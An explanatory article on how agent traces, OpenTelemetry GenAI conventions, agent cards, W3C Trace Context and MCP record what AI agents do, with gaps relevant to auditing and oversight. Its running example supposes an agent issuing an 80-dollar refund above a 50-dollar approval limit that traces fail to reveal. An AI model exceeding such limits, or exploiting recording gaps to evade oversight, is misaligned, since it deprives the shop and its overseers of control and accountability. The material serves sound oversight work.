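# Runtime traces and telemetry conventions as records of what AI agents did

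## What are agent traces, telemetry conventions and agent cards?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions and carry them out with tools such as a database search, a payment service or a file editor. An agent trace is a step-by-step record that software makes of one such run as it happens. A telemetry convention is an agreement on the names and meanings of the fields in such records. An agent card is a document, usually written before anyone uses the agent, that states what the agent is for and what it can do.

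For example, a shop might use an AI agent for customer service. A customer asks for their money back, and the agent looks up the order and issues an 80-dollar refund. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above 50 dollars. Someone at the shop may later want to know what the agent did, whether anyone approved it, and who should be held responsible if nobody did. The answers they can find depend on what the software recorded.

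### The agent loop and where records come from

The model only takes in text and puts out text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including accessing the order database. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness of Codex, the company's suite of software agents, as providing the core loop and execution logic.

In the refund case, the harness assembles an input from the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with stated arguments. Here it requests the order lookup with an order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and sends the longer input back to the model. The model then requests the refund tool with the amount 80, and the harness runs it. On the third pass, the model writes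 a reply to the customer and requests no tool, which ends the loop.

Code can record every hand-over in this loop. The harness can log what it sends to the model, what the model returns, and each tool call with its arguments, result and timing. The payment service can keep its own record of the calls it receives. The operating system can also record activity at its own boundary, independently of what the harness reports. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) points to a tool called AgentSight that matches a model's prompts with events in the operating system's kernel.

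The paper's own logging framework sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the calls inside the agent program, with their arguments, return values and durations. The cognitive surface holds prompts, outputs and any reasoning text the model writes, and the contextual surface holds traffic with databases, web services and files. The framework fills the operational surface by wrapping each public method of the agent in code that emits one event when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails. The paper presents a design and gives no measurements to support its claim of minimal overhead.

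It matters a good deal where the record comes from. A harness can record that it called the refund tool and that the tool returned "success", but the money is in another system. Anthropic makes this distinction in its engineering guidance on testing agents. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls and reasoning, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. (Anthropic gives "trace" as another word for transcript. In the telemetry sense, which the next part explains, a trace need not contain any of the text.)

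### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry is data that running software emits about its own operation, and the code that emits it is called instrumentation. The vocabulary for agents comes largely from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common standard for all kinds of telemetry. Its *Observability primer* defines the basic units.

A log is a message with a timestamp, such as "refund issued, 80.00". Nothing ties a log line to a particular request, so a shop with 300 conversations under way may be unable to tell which one produced the line. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of lookups that fail, so it doesn't show individual runs.

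A span records a single operation. It has a name, a start, an end and attributes, which are named details about the operation. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. The spans share a trace identifier, and each one except the first also has its parent's identifier, so a program can rebuild the trace as a tree. The root span, at the top of the tree, covers the request from start to finish.

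For agents, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a root span for the agent's run, with a child span for each call to the model and each use of a tool. Cut down to four spans, the refund looks like this:

```
invoke_agent customer-service       the whole run
├── chat                            the model requests the lookup
├── execute_tool look_up_order
└── execute_tool issue_refund
```

A full trace would have two more chat spans, one for the model call that requested the refund and one for the call that produced the reply. Unlike unlinked log lines, even the short tree ties the lookup and the refund to the same customer's run, and the start times give their order.

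The tree has no span for an approval. The trace would look the same whether nobody approved the refund or a manager approved it in an e-mail program that nobody had instrumented.

### From web search to agents

Google built one of the best-known early tracing systems for its web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) starts with the example of a web search. A single search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who noticed slow results could not tell which service was at fault, and might not even know which services were involved.

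Dapper attached an identifier to each traced request and passed it along with every call from one program to the next, so that the records could be joined afterwards. Other researchers had tried to infer the links statistically from the times of messages, which requires no change to the programs but needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Tagging was practical at Google because nearly all its programs used the same few libraries for communication and control flow. The team added the instrumentation to those libraries in under 1,000 lines of C++, so most application programmers never had to think about it.

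Dapper kept only a sample of traces, and its designers found that one request in thousands was enough for many common uses. Sampling works for finding out why searches are slow, because slow searches recur. But a shop that needs to examine one particular refund issued by an agent can't rely on sampling, because the trace of that refund may not have been kept.

Dapper also recorded the names of the methods that programs called but not the data passed to them, because that data might include information engineers had no right to see. Telemetry for AI models is similarly limited by default. According to OpenTelemetry, it includes model names, token counts (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and durations, but omits prompts and tool arguments. With those settings, the trace would show that the refund tool ran and how long it took, but not the figure of 80 dollars.

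Dapper also could not detect processes that emitted no trace data, so Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate how much of Google's software it covered.

Outside Google, each vendor of telemetry tools had its own format and instrumentation libraries. According to OpenTelemetry's history of the project, a company that wanted to switch vendors had to replace the libraries in its code. Two open projects, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus, tried to fix this. Sigelman, who had led the Dapper paper and co-created OpenTracing, and McLean, the product manager for OpenCensus, wrote in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (2019) that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two of them. The projects merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry, under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software. The foundation gave OpenTelemetry "graduated"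 status, its mark of a mature project, in May 2026.

In April 2024 OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an explainer from a database vendor, the group first aimed only to define standard fields for an application's calls to a language model, such as the model's name, the tokens used and the time taken. Existing fields, such as the method of a web request or the type of a database, were no use for describing a model call. The group later extended its scope to agents and their tools.

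### Why shared names matter

OpenTelemetry's protocol fixes the format of the data so that any compatible tool can receive it. OpenTelemetry also has semantic conventions, which it defines as a common set of attributes that give the data meaning. These specify names, units and valid values. Programs that follow the protocol but not the conventions can still record the same thing under different names or in different units.

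Dash0's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions Explained (with Examples)*, a guide from another vendor, gives the example of one service recording a web request's status as "status_code" and another recording it as "http_status_code", so a search for one name misses the other. People notice this fairly quickly. It is worse when the names agree but the measurements differ, as when two services both report a request's duration but use different units or start timing at different moments.

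The same problem can affect the most important facts in agents' records, such as whether a person approved a refund. Suppose the shop runs two agents from different suppliers, and both write a field called "approved" on each refund. One sets it to "true" after a manager clicks a button, and the other does so when the refund passes an automatic fraud check. The receiving software accepts both, so a report on compliance with the 50-dollar rule would count every refund the second agent marked "true" as approved by a person.

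The generative AI conventions are still changing, and they only help if people know which version a program follows. According to Greptime, one release renamed the field for the company that supplies the model, so a search for the old name finds nothing in newer data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older version unless the user opts in to the newer one. This spares users a sudden break but leaves both versions in use. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they were marked there as in development and that the repository had no official release by August 21.

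### Cards

Cards began as a way to publish facts about a model for people who had not built it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses, its test results for different groups and conditions, and its known limits. A system card covers the whole deployed system around a model and, according to *Policy Cards* (2025), usually covers risks, mitigations and performance figures. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises at the boundary of the whole system and not in the model alone.

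The machine-readable agent card is more recent, and its readers are mostly programs. In A2A, a protocol that lets one agent find another and delegate work to it, the agent card is a structured file that an agent's server publishes. It lists the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, network address and login requirements. Google proposed the protocol in 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation later that year, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

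All of these contain what an author declares about a system, whereas a trace contains what instrumentation recorded in one run. The shop's card might state that the agent seeks approval for refunds above 50 dollars, and the card would not change if the agent refunded 80 dollars without asking. Cards also go out of date: *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that documentation often isn't updated when the model changes, and that version numbers are haphazard or missing.

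The rule an agent must follow may appear in neither its card nor its trace. *Policy Cards* argues that existing cards describe how developers trained or tested a system but not how it must behave under the constraints of a particular deployment. The paper proposes an additional machine-readable document that sets out those rules and the evidence that must accompany the system's decisions. Without a document like this, a person who has the card and the trace of the 80-dollar refund might still not know that the refund exceeded a 50-dollar limit.

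### Observability, monitoring and auditing

Writers on agents often treat these three as one. AlSayyad and colleagues, for example, present a single logging framework as the basis for security, accountability and real-time monitoring.

The term "observability" comes from control theory, where, as Sigelman and McLean explain, it measures how well someone can understand a system's internals from its outputs alone. A software system is observable if an engineer can answer a new question, such as why the agent chose a refund over a replacement, from data the system already emits.

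Monitoring is narrower. Dynatrace, a vendor of such tools, describes traditional monitoring as watching individual metrics for signs of trouble, without the overall context. The shop monitors its agent if it sets an alarm for more than 20 refunds in an hour, but a single improper refund of 80 dollars would not trigger it.

Auditing means checking conduct against a rule, often by someone who neither built nor runs the system. An auditor needs the record of the particular run, the rule in force that day, and some reason to believe that nobody has altered either. Telemetry can serve this purpose, as an early example from Google shows. Sigelman and colleagues report that Google used Dapper to check whether programs met its policies on authentication and encryption. They had not planned for this use, but they thought it gave more assurance than auditing the source code. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent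 Observability* lists monitoring and troubleshooting as the typical uses of telemetry and, for agents, adds providing input to evaluation tools. Engineers can do all of that with a sample of traces that they delete after a few weeks, but an auditor often needs a particular run, which may be missing from the sample or already deleted.

Whether a record is good enough depends on its purpose. To hold people to account, the shop needs a record that connects the refund to whoever gave the agent its powers and whoever should have approved the payment, in a form that an outsider can rely on. To investigate an incident, someone has to reconstruct what happened and why, possibly months later and with questions that nobody foresaw when they wrote the instrumentation.

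Overseeing an agent while it works requires trace data to arrive quickly. Dapper usually delivered its data in under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2 percent could take many hours. Fifteen seconds is quick for an engineer investigating a slow service, but a supervisor who wants to stop an 80-dollar refund needs the harness to hold the payment until a person has reviewed it.

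## What do the OpenTelemetry conventions record about an agent's run?

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI define a type of span for each kind of step an agent takes and list the attributes that belong on each type. By default, the spans hold names, identifiers, times and counts, but none of the text of the run.

Nearly all the attributes have names that start with `gen_ai.`, as in `gen_ai.agent.name`. The names below omit that prefix.

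### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry gives each attribute one of four requirement levels:

- Required: instrumentation must always record it.
- Conditionally required: instrumentation must record it when a stated condition holds, for example if the operation ended in an error.
- Recommended: instrumentation should record it by default if the value is easy to obtain, but may leave it out.
- Opt-in: instrumentation should record it only if the user has turned it on.

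The conventions require only one attribute on a tool's span, the operation name, which is always `execute_tool`. The tool's own name is a recommended attribute. A developer could meet every strict requirement and still record a refund in a span that shows only that the agent ran some tool at 14:02. Spans usually show more, because the specification also recommends including the tool's name in the span's name.

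The agent's id, name and version are conditionally required, which means a trace must include them only "when available". If nobody gave the agent a version number, a trace without one still follows the conventions.

Receiving software doesn't normally reject spans that break these rules, but OpenTelemetry has a tool, Weaver, that checks telemetry against the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents instrument a framework and use Weaver to check the telemetry it emits, before engineers review the work. The project is trying this because engineers spend a lot of time instrumenting new frameworks and keeping up with later changes to them. This kind of check can detect a missing attribute, but not an out-of-date agent version number.

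### The operations

The table below follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, but leaves out model settings such as temperature. A span's kind is CLIENT if the program recording it was calling another program, and INTERNAL if the work took place inside the same program.

| Span name | Kind | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
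|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent {agent}` | CLIENT | operation, provider | agent id, name and version; requested model; error type | server address | instructions |
| `invoke_agent {agent}`, remote | CLIENT | operation, provider | agent id, name and version; conversation id; requested model; error type | token counts, finish reasons, server address | instructions, messages, tool definitions |
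| `invoke_agent {agent}`, local | INTERNAL | operation, provider | as for remote | token counts, finish reasons | as for remote |
| `invoke_workflow {workflow}` | INTERNAL | operation | workflow name, error type | none | messages |
| `chat {requested model}` | CLIENT | operation, provider | conversation id, requested model, error type | responding model, token counts, finish reasons, server address | instructions, messages, tool definitions |
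| `execute_tool {tool}` | INTERNAL | operation | error type | tool name, tool call id | arguments, result |

A `create_agent` span records that a program set up an agent, usually on a remote service. If the shop runs its agent from its own code, it will probably have no such span. If it uses a hosted service, it might have set up the agent months before the refund. The span would be in a different trace, and an investigator would have to match the two traces by the agent's id. The conventions don't define what counts as a new version of an agent, so the shop could rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the version at 1.4.0, and the traces would not show that anything had changed.

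The `invoke_agent` span covers a run of the agent and is the root of the refund trace. It has a remote form for agents on another service, such as OpenAI's Assistants API or AWS Bedrock Agents, and a local form for agents that run inside the calling program, such as those built with LangChain or CrewAI. If the shop's agent is local, the shop's instrumentation can record every model call and tool use beneath the agent span. If the agent is remote, the shop's span covers only the request and the wait for an answer. The shop sees the steps in between only if the service shares its spans and both sides pass on the trace identifier.

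A customer who writes again the next day will normally start a new run and so a new trace. The conversation id links the two traces. Instrumentation should record the id when it is readily available, for example when the framework stores the conversation history. If the shop's own code stores the history, the shop's developers have to add the id themselves.

An `invoke_workflow` span covers a process that involves several agents, such as one that sorts customers' messages and another that handles refunds. Instrumentation should report this span only if it can reliably tell such a process from a single agent. The CrewAI framework has a separate concept of a crew of agents, so its instrumentation should report workflow spans. In ADK, another framework, the coordinator is itself an agent, so instrumentation should report an `invoke_agent` span. A company that uses both frameworks and searches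 only for workflow spans will miss the multi-agent processes in ADK.

A `chat` span covers one call to a model. Its most useful attributes for documentation are the requested model, which is the name the harness sent, and the responding model, which is the one that produced the answer. In an example from Greptime, a program requests gpt-4o and the answer comes from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An investigator who wants to repeat the refund run six months later needs the dated name, because the general name may lead to a different model by then. But the conventions only recommend recording the responding model. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also listed it on the agent span, but the edition with separate remote and local forms does not.

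A chat span must include the provider's name, but the name may be wrong. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so instrumentation for OpenAI's library may record "openai" when another company ran the model. The specification allows for this and suggests using the model names and server address to identify the real system.

Holloran (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that a chat span should also cover any automatic retries. If the model's service rejects two attempts and accepts the third, the trace should have one chat span whose duration includes all three.

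Token counts are hard to compare across providers. Providers often cache the start of an input that they have processed before, and charge less for that part. Under the conventions, the input count should include cached tokens. According to Holloran, OpenAI includes them in its input count, but Anthropic counts only the uncached tokens there and reports the rest separately. Suppose an input has 10,000 tokens and 9,000 of them come from the cache. Instrumentation that copies the provider's count will record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. To follow the conventions, it has to add Anthropic's figures together. The agent span also has token fields, so a program that adds up every span in a trace may count the same tokens twice.

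An `execute_tool` span records the harness running a tool. The specification doesn't list an agent name or conversation id among its attributes, so if the refund span loses its parent, its own attributes don't show which agent or customer it belonged to.

Tool spans may also be missing altogether. The shop's own code often runs the tools, and a library that instruments only model calls doesn't record those runs. OpenTelemetry therefore encourages developers to write spans by hand for tools that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. If the shop's developers skipped this, the trace would show three model calls and no refund. Wang describes a similar gap in records from a gateway, a server that passes requests on to models and tools. The gateway records only the traffic that goes through it.

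All of these operations record an error type, such as `timeout` or the code 500, if they end in an error. This covers only software failures, so an improper refund that goes through has a span that looks like any other. A trace can also show an error for a refund that did take place, if the payment service sends the money but its response arrives too late.

### Recording the text

Every attribute that holds text from the run is opt-in, including the instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the arguments and results of tools. OpenTelemetry explains that instructions and messages are sensitive and often large, so recording them can be expensive and can conflict with regulations. Companies may also need to give different people access to customers' data and to operational data. For example, an engineer investigating why the shop's agent is slow needs the durations but not customers'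 complaints or home addresses. Holloran adds that a company's telemetry vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

Size is a bigger problem for agents than for single model calls. The input messages on a chat span are the whole history that the harness sent, so each new span stores the earlier text again. If a run makes 100 model calls, and the input starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 with each call, the last input is 50,500 tokens, but the inputs on all the chat spans add up to about 2.6 million.

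OpenTelemetry sets out three modes for handling this text:

- Record none of it. This is the default.
- Record it as attributes on the spans. This suits testing before release, or other cases where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply.
- Store it elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production when volume or sensitivity is a concern.

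With external storage, the shop could let all its engineers see the traces but let only the complaints team open the text. OpenTelemetry has not yet agreed on a format for the reference to the stored text, and the specification only has a "TODO" in its place, so two suppliers may well record the reference under different names.

The text of a model call can also go into an event, which is a structured log entry. According to Greptime, this lets a company store the text under a different policy from the traces. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry doesn't support events in every programming language yet.

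Holloran describes a content-capture setting, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, with four values: `NO_CONTENT` (the default), `SPAN_ONLY`, `EVENT_ONLY` and `SPAN_AND_EVENT`. Greptime, writing seven months earlier, calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` and sets it to "true". A developer who copies the wrong setting for their library might think content capture is on and find out only after an incident that it wasn't.

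The specification also describes an upload hook, a function that the shop's developers write and the instrumentation calls with the span and the instructions, inputs and outputs of a model call. The hook can upload the text and add a reference to it to the span. Instrumentation should call the hook even if the content attributes are off, and whether or not the trace is sampled. So a shop that keeps 1 trace in 100 could still keep the text of every refund conversation. Most of the matching traces would be gone, so the hook would need to save the trace identifier and the time with the text.

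Instrumentation doesn't have to support the hook. The specification also lists only the model's instructions, inputs and outputs as data the hook receives, not tool results. The hook would still receive the 80 dollar amount, because the model's output contains the tool call. It would receive the result of the refund only as part of the input to the next model call. If the harness crashed after the refund and before that call, the store would contain the refund request but no record of whether the refund went through. The hook can also change the text, for example to remove card numbers, and the content attributes should then hold the changed version.

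### The refund trace with and without text

With default settings, a well-instrumented local agent might produce the trace below. The values are invented. To save space, the listing gives the provider, conversation id and requested model only once and omits the operation names, which repeat the first word of each span's name. Square brackets mark what the trace cannot show.

```
invoke_agent customer-service              INTERNAL   5.1 s
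│     provider.name          example-ai
│     agent.id               agent-17
│     agent.name             customer-service
│     agent.version          1.4.0
│     conversation.id        conv-4821
│     request.model          model-a
│     [no instructions, customer's message or reply]
│
├── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.3 s
│     response.model         model-a-2026-10-01
│     response.finish_reasons   tool_calls
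│     usage.input_tokens     900
│     usage.output_tokens    30
│     [no tool request]
│
├── execute_tool look_up_order             INTERNAL   0.2 s
│     tool.name              look_up_order
│     tool.call.id           call_1
│     [no order number, no order details]
│
├── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.2 s
│     response.model         model-a-2026-10-01
│     response.finish_reasons   tool_calls
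│     usage.input_tokens     1010
│     usage.output_tokens    35
│     [no tool request]
│
├── execute_tool issue_refund              INTERNAL   0.7 s
│     tool.name              issue_refund
│     tool.call.id           call_2
│     [no order number, no amount, no result]
│
└── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.6 s
      response.model         model-a-2026-10-01
      response.finish_reasons   stop
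      usage.input_tokens     1065
      usage.output_tokens    60
      [no reply]
```

The trace shows that version 1.4.0 of the agent looked up an order and then ran the refund tool, and that neither step ended in an error. The finish reasons show that the model stopped twice to request a tool and once because it had finished. But the trace doesn't record the refund amount, so a reader can't tell whether the 50-dollar rule applied.

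With content capture on, the spans keep all of those attributes and gain the ones with a plus sign:

```
invoke_agent customer-service              INTERNAL   5.1 s
│   + system_instructions    the shop's instructions to the agent
│   + input.messages         the customer's request for money back
│   + output.messages        the final reply
│
├── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.3 s
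│   + system_instructions    the same instructions
│   + input.messages         the customer's request
│   + output.messages        call_1: look_up_order, order 5512
│
├── execute_tool look_up_order             INTERNAL   0.2 s
│     tool.call.id           call_1
│   + tool.call.arguments    order 5512
│   + tool.call.result       one kettle, 80.00 dollars, delivered
│
├── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.2 s
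│   + system_instructions    the same instructions
│   + input.messages         the history so far, with the order details
│   + output.messages        call_2: issue_refund, order 5512, 80.00
│
├── execute_tool issue_refund              INTERNAL   0.7 s
│     tool.call.id           call_2
│   + tool.call.arguments    order 5512, 80.00
│   + tool.call.result       success
│
└── chat model-a                           CLIENT     1.6 s
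    + system_instructions    the same instructions
    + input.messages         the history so far, with the refund result
    + output.messages        the final reply
```

In the first trace, `call_2` on the refund span matches nothing, because the chat span doesn't include the model's request. The tool call id is much more useful in the second trace, where an investigator can use it to compare what the model requested with what the harness ran. If the model had requested a refund of 40 dollars and the tool span showed 80, the investigator would look for the fault in the shop's code, not the model's output.

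The second trace also contains the instructions. If the shop wrote the 50-dollar rule into them, a reader can see that the model received it. If the rule is only in the staff handbook, it appears in neither trace. (Some providers' interfaces have no separate place for instructions, in which case they appear among the input messages.)

Neither trace shows an approval. OpenTelemetry lists nine standard operation names for agent spans, and none is for a human decision, although developers may add their own names. Wang mentions newer operations for planning and memory, but these don't cover human decisions either. He also points out that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

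### Versions 1.37 to 1.41

A shop's traces may lack some of these fields because its instrumentation follows an older version. Greptime lists the main changes:

| Version | Changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for messages; `provider.name` replaces `system` |
| 1.38 | Evaluation event; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for tool servers |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans; counts of cached tokens |
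| 1.41 | Workflow spans; reasoning tokens; separate remote and local agent spans; tool name in the span's name |

Before version 1.37, instrumentation emitted a separate event for every message. Long conversations produced so many events that people found them hard to search and match up. Version 1.37 replaced these events with the three attributes in the second trace, which record instructions, inputs and outputs. The attributes can go either on the span or in a single event for the whole model call.

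The evaluation event in version 1.38 records a judgement on an answer, with a numerical score and a label. In Greptime's example, a program that rates relevance scores an answer 0.85 and labels it "relevant". OpenTelemetry doesn't do the rating, so the shop would have to run its own evaluator. The event would give the result a standard place beside the trace.

Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards its answer. A reader could learn from the count that the model generated 2,000 reasoning tokens before it requested the refund, but not what it wrote in them.

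Many existing systems may produce none of this, because instrumentation that followed version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep the old fields until the user opts in. The shop opts in by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. The instrumentation then emits the newest version it supports instead of the old one.

### Are the conventions stable?

The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry labels its specifications for agent spans and model calls "Development", along with every `gen_ai` attribute in them. The only stable attributes in these specifications are general ones, such as the error type and the server address, which OpenTelemetry also uses for other software. News coverage can make the conventions look more settled than they are. Business Tech Navigator, a news site, presents them as a release that standardises how programs record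 model requests, planning loops and tool use, and it lists an attribute for a tool's status that isn't in OpenTelemetry's specification of the tool span.

The generative AI conventions moved to a separate repository in May and June 2026. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the new repository to 5 May and shows no tagged versions there that month. According to Wang, release 1.42.0 of the main conventions moved the definitions out in June so that the generative AI group could change and number them on its own schedule. The main repository now labels the old definitions "deprecated" only because they have moved. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers to the new repository.

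Wang found no official release in the repository by 21 August, and Holloran wrote on 4 December that everything in it was still in Development. Attribute names keep changing. For example, the specifications quoted above use `cache_creation` in the name for tokens that a provider writes to its cache, while Holloran's code uses `cache_write`.

Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. Greptime names Datadog as one of the first commercial platforms to support version 1.37 and later. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude platform to the tools they already use.

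A renamed field is a small nuisance for an engineer looking at last week's traces, but a bigger problem for a shop that keeps refund traces for years. OpenTelemetry data can carry a schema URL, a web address that identifies the version of the conventions it follows. The new repository's front page has a heading for the schema URL, but only "TODO" under it. Until OpenTelemetry publishes a release with a version number, the shop would have to keep its own record of which version of which library produced each trace.

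## How is a run followed across tool servers, other agents and companies?

Software can follow a run across several systems if each system passes the trace identifier along with its requests and somebody can read all the spans together.

Suppose the shop's payment service belongs to another company. Any record of what happened between the shop's refund request and the "success" response, such as a fraud check and a bank transfer, would be the payment company's.

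### Passing on the trace identifier

The usual way to pass on the identifier is a header called `traceparent`, a line of text that a program adds to a web request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines it. The shop's refund request might carry this one:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

Hyphens separate its four fields:

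| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace id | `0af7...319c` | The whole trace |
| Parent id | `b7ad...3331` | The caller's current span, here the shop's `issue_refund` span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded the trace (`00` means that it did not) |

The payment company's span joins the shop's trace in four steps:

1. The shop's instrumentation starts the `issue_refund` span and writes its id and the trace id into the header.
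2. The payment company's instrumentation reads the header and checks that both ids are valid.
3. It starts a span with a new id, the same trace id, and the shop's span as parent.
4. If the payment company then calls a bank, it sends the header on with the same trace id, but puts its own span's id in the parent field.

The header contains only identifiers. The shop and the payment company each send their spans to their own telemetry store, so a shared trace id doesn't by itself let the shop see the payment span.

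A service that records nothing can forward the header unchanged. The tree then lacks that service, but the spans on either side of it still connect. If a service drops the header or sends a malformed one, the next service that records spans creates a new trace id, and the trace splits in two. The shop will find the split hard to notice, because its refund span has no children, just as it would if the payment company kept no traces.

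A company may also split the trace on purpose. W3C warns that an outsider could forge trace ids, or mark every request as recorded and run up the receiver's telemetry bill. A receiver can also use the ids to link requests and draw conclusions about the caller. Under the W3C standard, services may start a new trace to avoid such privacy risks, but should do so as little as possible.

Spans can be missing even when every company keeps the trace id. The flag that marks a request as recorded is only a recommendation, and a busy receiver may keep fewer traces than its caller. For example, the shop could store all of its own spans for a refund while the other company stores none of the payment spans.

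W3C is working on two additions. One would let a response carry trace information back to the caller. The other, baggage, is a format for passing along properties that the application chooses. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still lists both as candidate recommendations, a late draft stage. With baggage, the shop could send the id of the manager who approved the refund, but the payment company would have no evidence of the approval beyond the shop's claim.

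### Tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The harness contains an MCP client, and the tool's operator runs an MCP server. The client sends `tools/list` to get a list of the server's tools and `tools/call` to run one. The payment company could offer its refund tool to any shop's agent this way.

This makes it easy to add tools whose inner workings the shop can't see. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Volkov and Eckel pointed out that an engineer who sees an agent call a tool may not see what the tool does.

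An MCP server can be a web service, but it can also be a program on the same machine that exchanges messages with the client through a pipe. A pipe has no headers, so OpenObserve, a telemetry vendor, recommends sending the trace context inside the message, which works in both cases. MCP has a metadata field for this, `_meta`. Simplified, the refund request looks like this:

```
method              tools/call
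name                issue_refund
arguments           order 5512, 80.00
_meta
    traceparent     00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The Model Context Protocol project wrote the key names into its specification to stop developers from choosing different ones. If one library wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another looked for `traceparent`, the trace would break. Some designs also send `traceparent` as an HTTP header. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, the request to run a tool includes this header, which a gateway can read without opening the message.

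Older libraries don't always pass on the context. The agent framework Strands Agents has to modify private code in version 1 of the official `mcp` package to attach a server's spans to the client's trace. Version 2 passes on the context without this modification.

#### The conventions for MCP spans

OpenTelemetry's conventions define a client span and a server span for each MCP request. Each span's name combines the method and the tool, as in `tools/call issue_refund`. Each span also records the method in `mcp.method.name` and the tool's name in the same attribute that `execute_tool` spans use. Recording the arguments is opt-in, as it is for `execute_tool` spans.

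The shop's harness already records an `execute_tool` span for the refund. If the MCP client recorded another span for the same call, a program that counts refund spans might find two refunds. Under OpenTelemetry's rule, MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to the existing span instead of creating a new one, if it can reliably detect that span.

GitHub's *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026) shows how the C# library for MCP applies the rule. Before creating a client span, the library checks whether the current span's operation name is `execute_tool`, and if so, it doesn't create another. The server still records its own span, since the server may belong to someone else. If the shop's developers wrote their tool span by hand and left out the operation name, the check would fail and the shop's side of the trace would contain the call twice.

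Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, wrote this change after a maintainer asked for complete compatibility with the conventions. Its first version lacked the check for an existing span and used the wrong format for span names, and the maintainer pointed out both problems. The finished version still left out the server's address, which the conventions recommend but don't require. A shop that used this library with two payment companies might be unable to tell from the span which company received the refund request.

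Other libraries have had similar gaps. According to a GitHub issue, instrumentation for OpenAI's agent library recorded requests for a list of tools as "unknown".

A failed tool call can look like a success because an MCP server normally reports the failure inside an ordinary response. Instrumentation that checks only whether a response arrived will miss the failure. According to another issue on GitHub, the FastMCP library did not mark the client's span as an error when a tool failed. If a shop's software had this fault and the payment company refused a refund, the trace could look as though the customer got the money.

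#### The July 2026 revision of MCP

Earlier versions of MCP could group a client's requests into a session, whose id OpenTelemetry records as `mcp.session.id`. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions in July 2026 so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Clients that use the new version have no session id to record.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect several calls now issues an identifier that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Recording arguments is opt-in, so default telemetry no longer contains this link. Calls in the same run still share a trace, but an investigator who wants to connect refunds made in separate runs on Monday and Tuesday may need the captured text of the calls.

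The revision also changed how a server asks for confirmation during a call. The server now returns `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the payment company asked the shop to confirm large refunds, its server would probably record two `tools/call` spans for one refund. An investigator would need the text of the messages to see that the first call moved no money. That text would also contain the answer, but it might not show whether a person or a program gave it.

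MCP servers can send log messages to their clients through the protocol, but the project has deprecated this feature. It will keep working for at least a year, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists OpenTelemetry and the server's own error output as replacements. Once the payment company's server stops sending log messages, the shop will depend on the company to share its telemetry.

### When one agent hands work to another

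The shop might use one agent to talk to customers and another to handle refunds. If both run in the same program, the instrumentation can put the refund agent's span directly under the customer agent's. If the refund agent runs elsewhere, the customer agent has to send the trace context with its message.

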